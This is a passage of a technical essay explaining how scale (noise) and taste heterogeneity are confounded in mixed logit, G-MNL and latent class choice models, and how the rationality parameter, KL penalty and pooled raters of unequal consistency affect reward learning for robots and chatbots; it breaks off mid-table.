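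In the first dataset, Ashkenazi Jews decided whether to have tests for Tay–Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis. A logit with the same coefficients for everyone had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Letting only the scale vary raised this to −3,223 with one extra parameter. A mixed logit reached −2,500 with 66 extra parameters, and G-MNL raised the log-likelihood by another 20 with two more parameters. G-MNL's estimate of τ was 0.45, which Fiebig and colleagues interpret to mean that someone at the 90th percentile of scale has coefficients 57% larger than average, and someone at the 10th percentile has coefficients 46% smaller.

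G-MNL was better at describing people at the extremes. In one pizza survey, 24 of the 328 respondents always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper one, while others chose almost at random. Describing the first two groups requires very large coefficients and describing the last requires very small ones, and both are rare under a normal distribution. The models' predictions differ as a result. Suppose one of two identical pizza services switches to all-fresh ingredients and charges $4 more. G-MNL predicts that 8% of people would almost certainly choose that service and 5% would almost certainly not, while the mixed logit predicts almost nobody at either extreme.

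Fiebig and colleagues also tested on simulated data whether BIC can detect scale variation, and it was right in 68 of 80 datasets. But whenever the simulated people had equal scales, their tastes followed a normal distribution, so the test can't show which model BIC would select if everyone were equally noisy and a few people had extreme tastes.

### Why scale variation looks like correlation

Hess and Rose accept that people may well differ in scale but argue that none of these models can measure how much. They start from the ordinary mixed logit, which estimates how θ_n varies between people and therefore already includes any variation in λ_n.

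Because λ_n multiplies every coefficient, a consistent person has large coefficients for everything and a noisy person has small ones. Scale variation therefore makes the coefficients rise and fall together, and if people differed only in scale, they would be perfectly correlated. A mixed logit that allows correlated coefficients can represent this pattern without a separate scale term. A mixed logit that assumes uncorrelated coefficients will probably exaggerate how much tastes differ, because it treats a shared rise or fall as a separate change in each coefficient.

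Splitting θ_n into λ_n and w_n doesn't help separate noise from taste, because the split model still has to fit the distribution of their product. If the ordinary mixed logit uses a distribution of the same shape, the two models are equivalent. If the shapes differ, one model may fit better only because of its shape. G-MNL multiplies a lognormal variable by a normal one, which gives a skewed distribution with more people at the extremes. Fiebig and colleagues compared this with a plain normal distribution, so their results on ten datasets may show only that coefficients aren't normally distributed.

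An analyst can therefore misread estimates that look clear. If the estimates vary across individuals only in λ_n, the assumed distribution of tastes may have been too rigid to fit the real differences. If they vary only in w_n, the estimated correlations between tastes may reflect differences in scale.

The two sides agree about most of the mathematics. Fiebig and colleagues write that the models are "just different ways of specifying the distribution of coefficient heterogeneity". The two sides disagree about whether a better fit is evidence of noise, and Hess and Rose have the stronger argument.

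### The Danish route choices

Hess and Rose illustrate the argument with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same coefficients for everyone | 2 | −11,378.70 |
| Scale-only | 3 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | 4 | −9,663.57 |
| Normal, uncorrelated, with scale term | 5 | −9,367.48 |
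| Normal, correlated | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal, correlated, with scale term | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | 4 | −9,462.84 |
| Lognormal, correlated | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated, with scale term | 5 | −9,326.45 |

The scale-only model's estimates are hard to believe, even though its gain of 1,121 units from one extra parameter looks like overwhelming evidence of unequal noise. A traveller one standard deviation above the median in log scale would have a λ 43 times the median, and the estimated value of an hour of travel time falls from 37.91 kroner to 8.65. The model gives everybody the same value of time, so travellers who always took the cheaper route, and therefore look extremely consistent, may have pulled it down.

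When the coefficients follow normal distributions, adding a scale term improves the fit by about 300 units, whether or not the tastes are correlated. Hess and Rose say earlier work would have taken this improvement as proof of unequal noise. But the normal distribution is a poor choice here, because in the uncorrelated model without a scale term, the fitted average and spread imply that about 35% of travellers prefer longer journeys.

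A lognormal distribution avoids this, because it keeps each coefficient's sign the same across individuals. It also makes the comparison fair, because the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal. With lognormal coefficients, the scale term adds nothing beyond what correlation between the coefficients already captures. The correlated model without a scale term and the uncorrelated model with one both have five parameters, and their log-likelihoods differ by 0.25, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. Both fit better than the six-parameter normal model with a scale term.

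The algebra shows why the fits match. The logarithm of a coefficient is the logarithm of λ plus the logarithm of the taste weight. If λ is independent of tastes, then

- variance of the log time coefficient = τ² + v_time
- variance of the log cost coefficient = τ² + v_cost
- covariance of the two = τ² + c

where v_time, v_cost and c are the variances and covariance of the log taste weights. The choices determine the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Hess and Rose also fitted a model with both correlated tastes and a scale term, which has one parameter too many. We can work out what all three models imply from their published estimates:

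| | Correlated, no scale term | Uncorrelated, with scale term | Correlated, with scale term |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | – | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Variance of log time coefficient | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| Variance of log cost coefficient | 5.39 | 5.61 | 5.63 |
| Covariance | 3.28 | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Median value of time (kroner an hour) | 26.3 | 26.2 | 26.7 |

The second model fixes c at zero, so it treats all the covariance as scale variation. The third allows c to vary and attributes almost none of the covariance to scale. Any τ from 0 to about 1.9 would fit equally well with a suitable c, so an analyst could report anything from no scale variation to a great deal. The models still give the same value of time, because λ cancels from it.

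### What each model can represent

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, apply the same reasoning to the other common models. In their example, people choose between household appliances that come with rebates and loans. Some people respond strongly to any financial offer, which raises the correlation between the rebate and loan coefficients. Others dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Scale variation also raises it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all three effects, and the analyst couldn't tell how much of it came from scale.

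| Model | What can vary between people | What the scale term picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit without correlations | Each coefficient separately | No scale term, and no room for scale variation |
| Mixed logit with all correlations | Coefficients in any combination | No scale term, but the correlations include scale variation |
| Scale-only | All coefficients by one shared factor | Any variation that a shared factor can imitate |
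| G-MNL with uncorrelated tastes | Each coefficient separately, plus a shared factor | Correlation from any source |
| G-MNL with correlated tastes | Coefficients in any combination | Variation closer to a lognormal than a normal shape |

A full mixed logit with ten coefficients has 45 correlations, which the usual G-MNL replaces with one parameter. This simplification is sometimes adequate, but because of the name "generalized", some researchers have wrongly thought that G-MNL is more general than a mixed logit. Hess and Train collected examples of this mistake from papers and reviewers' reports, including the claim that a mixed logit can't account for differences in scale.

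They also object to the common shortcut of not multiplying the constants for named options by λ_n. Fiebig and colleagues took it because the scale-only model often gave absurd estimates when they scaled those constants. Some people always pick the same option, and the model can fit them only by making the scale vary enormously. Leaving the constants unscaled may give a useful model, but the shared factor then no longer represents noise, because noise would shrink the constants too.

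The same requirement applies to a mixed logit. If an analyst keeps any coefficient the same for everyone, that coefficient can't rise and fall with the others, so the model rules out scale variation.

### Scale-adjusted latent classes

A latent class model divides people into a few classes, each with its own coefficients, instead of using a continuous distribution. The analyst estimates the coefficients and the share of people in each class without knowing which class each person belongs to. Sawtooth Software's *Scale Constraints*, a help page for market researchers, warns that the classes sometimes differ mainly in response error and hardly at all in preferences.

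Magidson and Vermunt proposed the scale-adjusted latent class model for this problem. It places each person in a taste class c and a scale class d, which gives them coefficients λ_d w_c. With six coefficients and two classes of each kind, the model has 15 parameters: 12 taste weights, one relative scale and two class shares. An ordinary latent class model with four classes has 27 parameters and, as Hess and Train note, is more flexible. The scale-adjusted model may be a good summary if it fits nearly as well, but people in a class with small coefficients may still be either choosing noisily or expressing weak preferences.

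Hess and Train's argument shows that these models don't separate differences in preference from differences in noise, although Davis and colleagues write that they effectively do. An option in Sawtooth's software uses the spread of a class's utilities as a rough measure of its scale, so it too treats a class that cares less as if it were noisier.

A reader who accepts the noise interpretation can still misread the results. Davis and colleagues fitted a scale-adjusted model with one taste class and two scale classes to 52 Chilean fishers' picks of their most and least important reasons. The more consistent class contains 25% of the fishers. The model also allows different noise in the two kinds of pick, which gives four possible references for the scale. The table shows three of the coefficients, measured against reason 6, with asterisks marking statistical significance.

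| Reference (scale set to 1) | Reason 5 | Reason 4 | Reason 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent class, most important | 1.296* | 0.986* | −73.035* |
| Consistent class, least important | 0.084 | 0.064 | −4.712* |
| Other class, most important | 0.022 | 0.017 | −1.265* |
| Other class, least important | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.082 |

Every row describes the same fitted model. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that fishers have clear views, with reasons 5 and 4 ahead of reason 6, and reason 7 far behind, while one who saw only the last would conclude that they pick at random. The third row describes how three quarters of the fishers chose the most important reason, and only the low ranking of reason 7 stands out there.

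Choice probabilities are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the reference. If offered only reasons 5 and 6, a fisher in the consistent class would pick reason 5 as more important 79% of the time, and a fisher in the other class would pick it 51% of the time.

The evidence for two scale classes is also weak. A quarter of the sample is about 13 people, and Davis and colleagues say that any large negative number would fit as well as −73. They looked for separate taste classes but couldn't reliably identify any, which isn't surprising with 52 people. The larger class may agree that reason 7 matters least and consider the others equally important. The paper reports the same log-likelihood, −855.25, for this model and the simpler one without scale classes. This is probably a copying error, since they would have had no reason to choose the larger model if it fit no better, but it means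 readers can't check how much the second class improved the fit.

### What an analyst can still say

If people's coefficients don't rise and fall in exact proportion, their tastes differ, because noise can't change anyone's trade-offs. In the Danish data, the scale-only model gives everyone the same value of time and fits about 930 units worse than the correlated lognormal model. Travellers therefore clearly differ in how they trade time against money, however noisy their choices are.

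Conclusions about scale must be much weaker. Hess and Train suggest comparing a mixed logit that allows all correlations between coefficients with a restricted version in which one shared factor produces them all. Each coefficient must have the same distribution in both models, so that only the correlations differ. If the test doesn't reject the restriction, the correlations are consistent with scale variation being their only source. This doesn't show that scale variation exists, and as with the two-dataset test, failure to reject may only reflect low power.

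Many practical questions don't require a separate estimate of noise. Greene and Hensher, in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010), suggest that ignoring scale variation may have little effect on estimated willingness to pay and predicted responses to price, compared with ignoring differences in taste. Leaving out correlations is riskier. Hess and Train warn that it can make willingness to pay seem to vary too much or too little between people. They also advise against using the standard G-MNL to estimate willingness to pay, because its price coefficient can be zero for some people, which leaves the average undefined.

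Hess and Train generally advise starting with a mixed logit that includes all the correlations, which standard software can now fit even with hundreds of parameters. An analyst may then simplify the model if the data allow. They cite tests by Keane and Wasi on ten datasets, in which the full model, the one-factor version and the uncorrelated version each fitted some datasets best. To learn about noise itself, an analyst has to add information, such as recorded features of the task or, as Hess and Rose suggest, a separate measure of how engaged each person was.

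Researchers haven't settled on a standard approach. ISPOR's *preference heterogeneity in stated choice data* gives this as one reason the professional society for health economics plans to write good-practice guidance. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, recommend considering a third option besides mixed logit and latent classes, a model that resembles a latent class model but allows more combinations of coefficients. Hess and Rose's argument applies to more flexible models too, so even if they fit people's choices better, the fit would not show who is noisy.

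*Taste or Scale?*, the 2026 demonstration with simulated patients and caregivers, used mixed logits rather than G-MNL because the scale term in G-MNL may pick up other kinds of correlation. However, it kept some coefficients the same for everyone in a group. By Hess and Train's reasoning, its models could therefore compare the noise of patients and caregivers as groups, but could not account for one patient being noisier than another.

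## Choosing or estimating a rationality parameter in reward learning

Researchers who train robots and chatbots on human choices also need a value for λ, their rationality parameter, and most set it to 1 without measuring it. To estimate it, they must either assume the size of the reward or use a task whose reward they already know.

### Boltzmann rationality

Most reward learning assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks option c with probability proportional to e^(λr(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and λ is the rationality parameter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives this formula from Gumbel noise. It is the same logit model, with systematic utility called "reward", so λ is the scale parameter. The name "rationality parameter" can mislead, because λ also falls when people respond sensibly to something the reward function leaves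 out.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula differently. They imagine a person who settles for choices that, on average, fall a certain amount short of the best available reward. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, and the Boltzmann formula describes the most random of them, so it adds no other assumption about the person. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of λ, and a larger shortfall means a smaller λ.

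This doesn't make λ easier to measure, because the shortfall is in units of reward. Ben picks the worse of two answers 25% of the time. If the answers differ in value by 1 to him, his average shortfall is 0.25. If he cares less and they differ by 0.5, his average shortfall is 0.125, even though his choices are the same in both cases.

The model also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. A person who demonstrates a task chooses among possible actions, and a person who presses a robot's stop button chooses when to stop it. Each kind of feedback can have its own λ.

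### Other quantities written β

Papers use β for the rationality parameter, but it is also the usual symbol for a penalty weight in chatbot training. Developers train the chatbot to maximise its average reward-model score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses β for this weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses τ, which Shen and colleagues use for a rater's temperature.

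Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the penalty weight β and the rationality parameter λ even easier to confuse. It defines a response's reward as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since the start of training. As a result, β multiplies a difference inside the logistic function, where λ would go, but it is still the penalty weight, and DPO sets λ to 1.

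A language model's sampling temperature is different again. It controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and has nothing to do with how randomly people judge the result. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used all three quantities in one experiment:

| Quantity | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter | How closely a rater's choices follow the reward | Between 0 and 1, varying by comparison |
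| KL penalty weight | How strongly training holds the model near its starting point | 0.04 |
| Sampling temperature | How randomly the model writes during training | 0.7 |

### Fixing the parameter at 1

When λ is set to 1, noisier choices lead to smaller estimated differences in reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true when a developer uses the model to pick the best of several responses, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

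The size of the rewards matters in training with a KL penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where β is the penalty weight. Since the fitted reward r is λu, the exponent is λu/β, and halving λ has the same effect as doubling β. A developer who switches to noisier raters and keeps the same penalty weight will get a chatbot that changes less in training. One who tunes the weight by trying several values may compensate without knowing it.

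Developers can also rescale the learned rewards before training an agent on them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They gave the learned rewards a constant standard deviation, which removes any effect of the overall scale. Rescaling can't correct for differences in λ between raters whose labels have already gone into the same reward model.

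### Normalising the reward

An analyst can estimate λ by fixing the size of the reward. Shen and colleagues do this by making each user's weights sum to one, so the coefficients λw sum to λ.

If Ana's coefficients for accuracy and clarity are again 2 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 0.5, Ana's λ is 3 and Ben's is 1.5. Ben appears noisier only because the constraint sets the total strength of preference to the same value for everyone.

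The result also depends on how we measure total strength. Some researchers instead require the weights to have a length of 1, meaning that their squares sum to one. Consider a third rater, Dan, who cares only about accuracy:

| Rater | Coefficients | λ if weights sum to 1 | λ if squared weights sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 and 1 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| Ben | 1 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Dan | 3 and 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

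Ana and Dan are equally consistent under one rule, while Dan is more consistent under the other. We can't tell from the choices which rule is better. Changing a quality's units has a similar effect, because it changes how much that quality adds to the total. Shen and colleagues divide each quality's scores by their standard deviation, which is reasonable but only a convention.

A normalisation also doesn't make λ easy to estimate from little data. In simulations that matched their assumptions, Shen and colleagues found that their 90% intervals for the coefficients λw contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. But intervals based only on their starting assumptions were about as wide and contained the true values about as often. The comparisons had therefore added little information about even the product of λ and the weights, let alone λ itself.

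### Fitting the parameter on a known reward

A researcher who knows the reward can solve for λ. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives λ for a single pair as the log-odds of picking the better option divided by the known difference in utility.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether fitting λ this way improves reward learning. A simulated person guided a robot through a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours, and the robot had to infer the reward for each colour. Ghosal and colleagues gave every vector of four rewards a length of 1, so λ had a definite meaning.

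The simulated person gave three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations, in which they moved through the grid themselves
- comparisons between two routes
- stops, in which they chose when to halt a route the robot had planned

For each kind of feedback, the robot first estimated λ from 20 pieces, five on each of four known rewards. The average error of these estimates was between 0.05 and 0.06. The robot then inferred a new reward from five more pieces of feedback, using the estimated λ, the true λ or the default value of 1.

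When the simulated person's true λ was well below 1, the robot behaved much worse with the default than with the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. When the true λ was above 1, the default was too low, but the robot behaved about as well with it as with the fitted or true value. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers who can't estimate λ accurately to err on the low side.

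Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot did as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 means it did no better than acting at random. For a simulated person who undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default λ, 0.11 with the fitted λ and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting λ didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about where their moves would take them, because the best-fitting λ varied from one reward to another and the value from the calibration tasks didn't carry over to the new reward.

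Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls were made slippery to make demonstrating hard. Fitting λ improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

Calibration worked here because the researchers could tell people what to value. That is easy with coloured squares, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the approach infeasible for most tasks. Calibrating this way also assumes that people are as consistent when pursuing an assigned reward as when expressing their own preferences.

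### Why overestimating does more harm

A robot that assumes a high λ expects almost no mistakes, so when a person makes one, it will accept a wrong reward under which the mistake looks like a good choice. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person's choice is worth Δ less than the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most e^(−λΔ), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed λ grows.

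For example, suppose a person's true λ is 1 and they make four comparisons. They pick the better option in three pairs where the options' rewards differ by 1, then the worse option in a pair where they differ by 2. The robot has two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that reverses the ranking within every pair, with gaps of 0.5.

| Assumed λ | Which reward the choices favour | Odds |
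|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | True reward | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | True reward | 1.4 to 1 |
| 5 | Rival | 9 to 1 |

If the assumed λ is five times too low, the robot still favors the correct reward but is less certain than it should be. The robot becomes confident in the wrong reward when the assumed λ is five times too high, because the single large mistake outweighs the three correct choices.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low λ does no harm when people choose perfectly, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever λ the robot assumes. This claim is too strong, because another reward can have a higher likelihood. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.8, and the person picks an option that is 1 better on the first feature and equal on the second. With λ set to 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 65%, but weights of 1 and 0 give it 73%. Still,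 when a perfect chooser compares two options, the true reward always gives their choice a probability of at least a half, because they never pick the worse one.

Underestimating λ can cause problems in other ways. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the inferred reward values with the true ones, rather than comparing the resulting behaviour, a λ that was too low increased the error. It also caused problems when the robot could choose what kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, λ was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed 1 for both underestimated the reliability of comparisons, so it asked for less useful feedback.

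The asymmetry also depends on fixing the size of the reward. A chatbot's reward model can usually produce scores on any scale, so a λ that is five times too high will just make the scores five times smaller. The advice to err low therefore applies to robots like the one in the grid, or to models that limit the size of the reward in some other way, but it is little help in choosing a single value for ordinary chatbot training.

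### Rationality that varies with the comparison

Rescaling the reward can't absorb a λ that differs between comparisons, because such a λ changes how much each comparison counts relative to the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how annotation conditions may change one rater's labels from session to session. A lower λ can represent a rater who becomes less consistent during a long shift, but not one whose tastes change.

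Horter and colleagues vary λ to counter cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a simple one. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a label reflects such a bias. The reward model then uses

λ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the threshold at which λ falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a λ of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula comes close to discarding the labels that the judge considers biased.

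They tested the method on two sets of questions about cognitive biases, BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000). For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one. They generated the labels rather than collecting them from people, with three labels marking the biased answer as better for every one marking the correct answer as better. They varied this ratio in further tests. They then trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a chatbot, and counted how often the chatbot answered new questions correctly.

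| Correct to biased labels in CogBias | Correct answers with λ fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The chatbot answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training. On BRU, the varying λ gave 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values, although the test set had only 21 questions. Truthfulness did not fall significantly on a general test.

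Fixing λ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1. We should expect this, because three biased labels outweigh one correct label whenever all four share the same λ, and changing that λ changes only the size of the fitted gap. With λ at 1, the gap is 1.10 in favour of the biased answer. If the correct label has a λ of 0.95 and each biased label has 0.05, the gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

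But a λ that depends on which answer the rater picked is no longer a scale parameter. Suppose the correct answer is worth 1 more than the biased one. The formula then gives a probability of 72% to a label preferring the correct answer and 49% to a label preferring the biased one, which adds up to 121%. In a model of choice, λ has to be the same whichever option the person picks. Horter and colleagues' λ is better understood as a weight for how much to trust each label.

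On BRU, they tried setting λ according to whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, regardless of the answer chosen. The chatbot was correct 9.4% of the time, about the same as with λ fixed at 1 (9.9%). When λ depended on the chosen answer, the chatbot was correct 54.6% of the time, so the improvement came from the judge's information about which answer was biased. On CogBias, the gain over a fixed λ was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

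The method is promising where questions have right answers and a language model can detect typical mistakes. It is harder to justify for matters of taste, where there is no correct answer to check against and the model may replace the raters' preferences with its own.

### A constant error rate

Boltzmann rationality leaves almost no room for mistakes when one option is far better, but real raters slip even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer completely at random 10% of the time. The probability of picking the better option becomes

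P = 0.05 + 0.9σ(λΔ),

where Δ is the true difference in reward. The 0.05 is there because half of the random answers are correct by luck. Researchers who simulate raters often include both kinds of noise. For example, *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, gives its simulated teachers a rationality parameter and a separate probability of reversing their answer.

If 10% of answers are coin flips, agreement on a pair can't exceed 95%, which is a log-odds of 2.94. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the coin flips will therefore never fit a larger gap, however many comparisons it sees. The table shows what it would fit to each pair, with λ at 1:

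| True gap | Agreement without coin flips | Agreement with 10% coin flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 94.97% | 2.94 |

A reward model trained on these labels would hardly distinguish a response that is much better from one that is overwhelmingly better.

Allowing for coin flips also limits the effect of a single mistake. In the example with four comparisons, the choices favoured the rival reward by 9 to 1 when the robot assumed a λ of 5. If the robot also assumes that 10% of choices are coin flips, the same choices favour the true reward by about 29 to 1, because the large mistake could have been a coin flip.

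Assuming the wrong error rate causes problems too. If raters answer at random only 2% of the time, they can agree 99% of the time on an easy pair. A model that assumes a 10% rate can't predict that much agreement, so it will make the estimated utility gap as large as its other settings allow.

### Detecting coin flips in the data

A change in λ multiplies every gap by the same number, so we can't detect it from choices. Coin flips, however, shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. In the table, the fitted gap is 89% of the true gap when the true gap is 1 but only 37% when it is 8, so no single multiplier can reproduce both.

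We can check for the pattern without knowing any of the true gaps. Suppose answer a is 2 better than b, and b is 2 better than c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of picking a over c equal the log-odds of picking a over b plus the log-odds of picking b over c, whatever λ is. If people answer 10% of comparisons by coin flip, the log-odds for the two closer pairs are 1.68 each, which add up to 3.36. The model therefore predicts that people will pick a over c 96.6% of the time, but they do so only 93.4% of the time.

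A rough calculation suggests that detecting this small difference reliably would take about 500 comparisons of each pair. The data also need to include pairs that are far apart in value, because when two options are close, answering 10% of comparisons by coin flip has almost exactly the same effect as reducing λ by 10%. Most chatbot datasets aren't suitable for this check because they usually compare each response only once, as Sun and colleagues point out. An analyst can still look for a ceiling by assuming that the reward depends on recorded features, but a wrong assumption could also make one appear.

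A ceiling on agreement can come from firm disagreement as well as from carelessness. If 5% of raters firmly prefer the answer that everyone else rejects, agreement will stop at 95%. Asking the same raters the same questions again can help distinguish the two causes, since a firm minority should repeat its answers.

Some newer methods let the error rate vary between comparisons. Xu and colleagues use features such as response length to predict the chance that a label is reversed, arguing that annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability, the probability that the label matches the true preference. Because any label could then be explained as an error, the method assumes that most labels are reliable and penalises exceptions.

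This flexibility makes an error rate harder to distinguish from a change in scale. Xu and colleagues use the reward gap itself as one of the features. Suppose a rater with a λ of 1 reverses their answer about 20% of the time on pairs whose true gap is 2. They will pick the better option 73% of the time, just as a rater with a λ of 0.5 and no reversals would. If the reversal rate falls in the right way as the gap grows, the two raters' choice probabilities will match on every pair. We can therefore distinguish errors from a lower λ from the shape of the data only if we restrict how the error rate depends on the gap, for example by assuming it is constant.

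## How pooling unequally consistent raters distorts reward gaps

Developers usually train a reward model on choices from many people, and often from several annotation projects. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons from two public datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and in-house data. The standard training method ignores who made each comparison, so it can't allow for differences in λ. According to *PEBS* (2026), it therefore treats differences in how raters use a scale as differences in reward. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that developers sometimes unknowingly assume that raters are equally consistent.

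If all raters had the same λ, not knowing its value would leave only the overall scale of the rewards uncertain. When λ differs between raters, pooling their choices can also distort the relative sizes of reward gaps, and sometimes change which response scores higher.

### The fitted gap is the log-odds of an average

Suppose rater i prefers response a to response b by Δ_i and has scale parameter λ_i. This rater picks a with probability σ(λ_iΔ_i). If many raters compare the pair, the share who pick a approaches the average of these probabilities, P̄. A Bradley–Terry model that can give the pair any gap will match that share, so

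fitted gap = ln(P̄ / (1 − P̄)), where P̄ = average of σ(λ_iΔ_i).

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the raters' average probability, not the average of their log-odds. Suppose one rater picks option *a* 98.2% of the time and another picks it 73.1% of the time. Their log-odds are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, but their probabilities average 85.7%, which has log-odds of 1.79. When every rater leans the same way, the pooled gap is never larger than the average of their log-odds. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality for averaging training labels that express degrees of confidence.

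A reward model is more constrained than this, because it gives each response a single score and the gaps between scores have to add up. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose choice probabilities come closest to those in the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The closest fit may still be poor. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example that no set of scores can reproduce, in which two thirds of the pooled choices favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The paper assumes that all raters are equally noisy, so the poor fit in its example comes from differences in taste. Unequal noise causes a milder misfit even when all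 raters have the same tastes.

### When every pair goes to the same mix of raters

Suppose all raters share one true reward, but half have a λ of 2 and half a λ of 0.5. Equal numbers of raters from each group judge every pair.

| True gap | Consistent half picks the better response | Noisy half picks it | Average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
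| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

True gaps of 2 and 0.5 become fitted gaps of 1.79 and 0.60, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 3. For very small gaps, the fitted gap is the true gap times the average λ, 1.25. At large gaps, the noisy raters make nearly all the wrong picks, so each extra unit of true gap adds only about 0.5 to the fitted gap. Coin-flip answers also compress large gaps, but they put a cap on the fitted gap too, which unequal values of λ do not.

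Pooling preserves the order of the responses, because every rater is more likely to pick the better one. But the pooled log-odds no longer add up across pairs. If three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0, the pooled log-odds are 1.11 for each neighbouring pair and 1.79 for the outer pair, instead of the 2.21 they would be if they added up. A model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs places neighbours 0.99 apart, which makes the outer gap 1.98. The learned gaps therefore depend on which pairs the dataset contains. An analyst who tested for coin flips by checking whether the log-odds add up would also get a false positive, because pooling produces the same pattern.

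### When each pool labels its own subject

Annotation projects often send different subjects to different people. Suppose a consistent pool (λ = 2) labels answers about programming and a noisy pool (λ = 0.5) labels answers about medicine. In both subjects, the better answer in a typical pair is worth 1 more than the other. The fitted gaps are 2 for programming and 0.5 for medicine.

The reward model ranks answers correctly within each subject, so testing how often it picks the better answer to a question would not detect the problem. The problem matters when the chatbot trains on rewards from both subjects together. Suppose a change to the chatbot makes its programming answers better by 1 and its medical answers worse by 3, and users ask about the two subjects equally often. The true total falls by 2, but the reward model counts the programming gain as 2 and the medical loss as 1.5. The learned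 total therefore rises by 0.5, and training will favour the change.

A smaller reward gap also acts like a stronger penalty for leaving the starting policy. Dividing the gap by four has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty weight β by four. Suppose β is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. After training, it gives the better programming answer 88% of the time and the better medical answer 62% of the time. With the true gaps, both figures would be 73%. The chatbot changes as if β were 0.5 for programming and 2 for medicine, even though the developer set it to 1 for both. Adjusting β raises or lowers both percentages together, so it can't correct the imbalance.

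### When two answers meet different raters

Unequal noise can even reverse the estimated order of two responses. Suppose x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.4, and no rater compares them directly. Instead, the noisy pool compares x with a reference answer worth 0, and the consistent pool compares y with the same reference.

| Response | True value | Raters' λ | Raters pick it over the reference | Fitted score |
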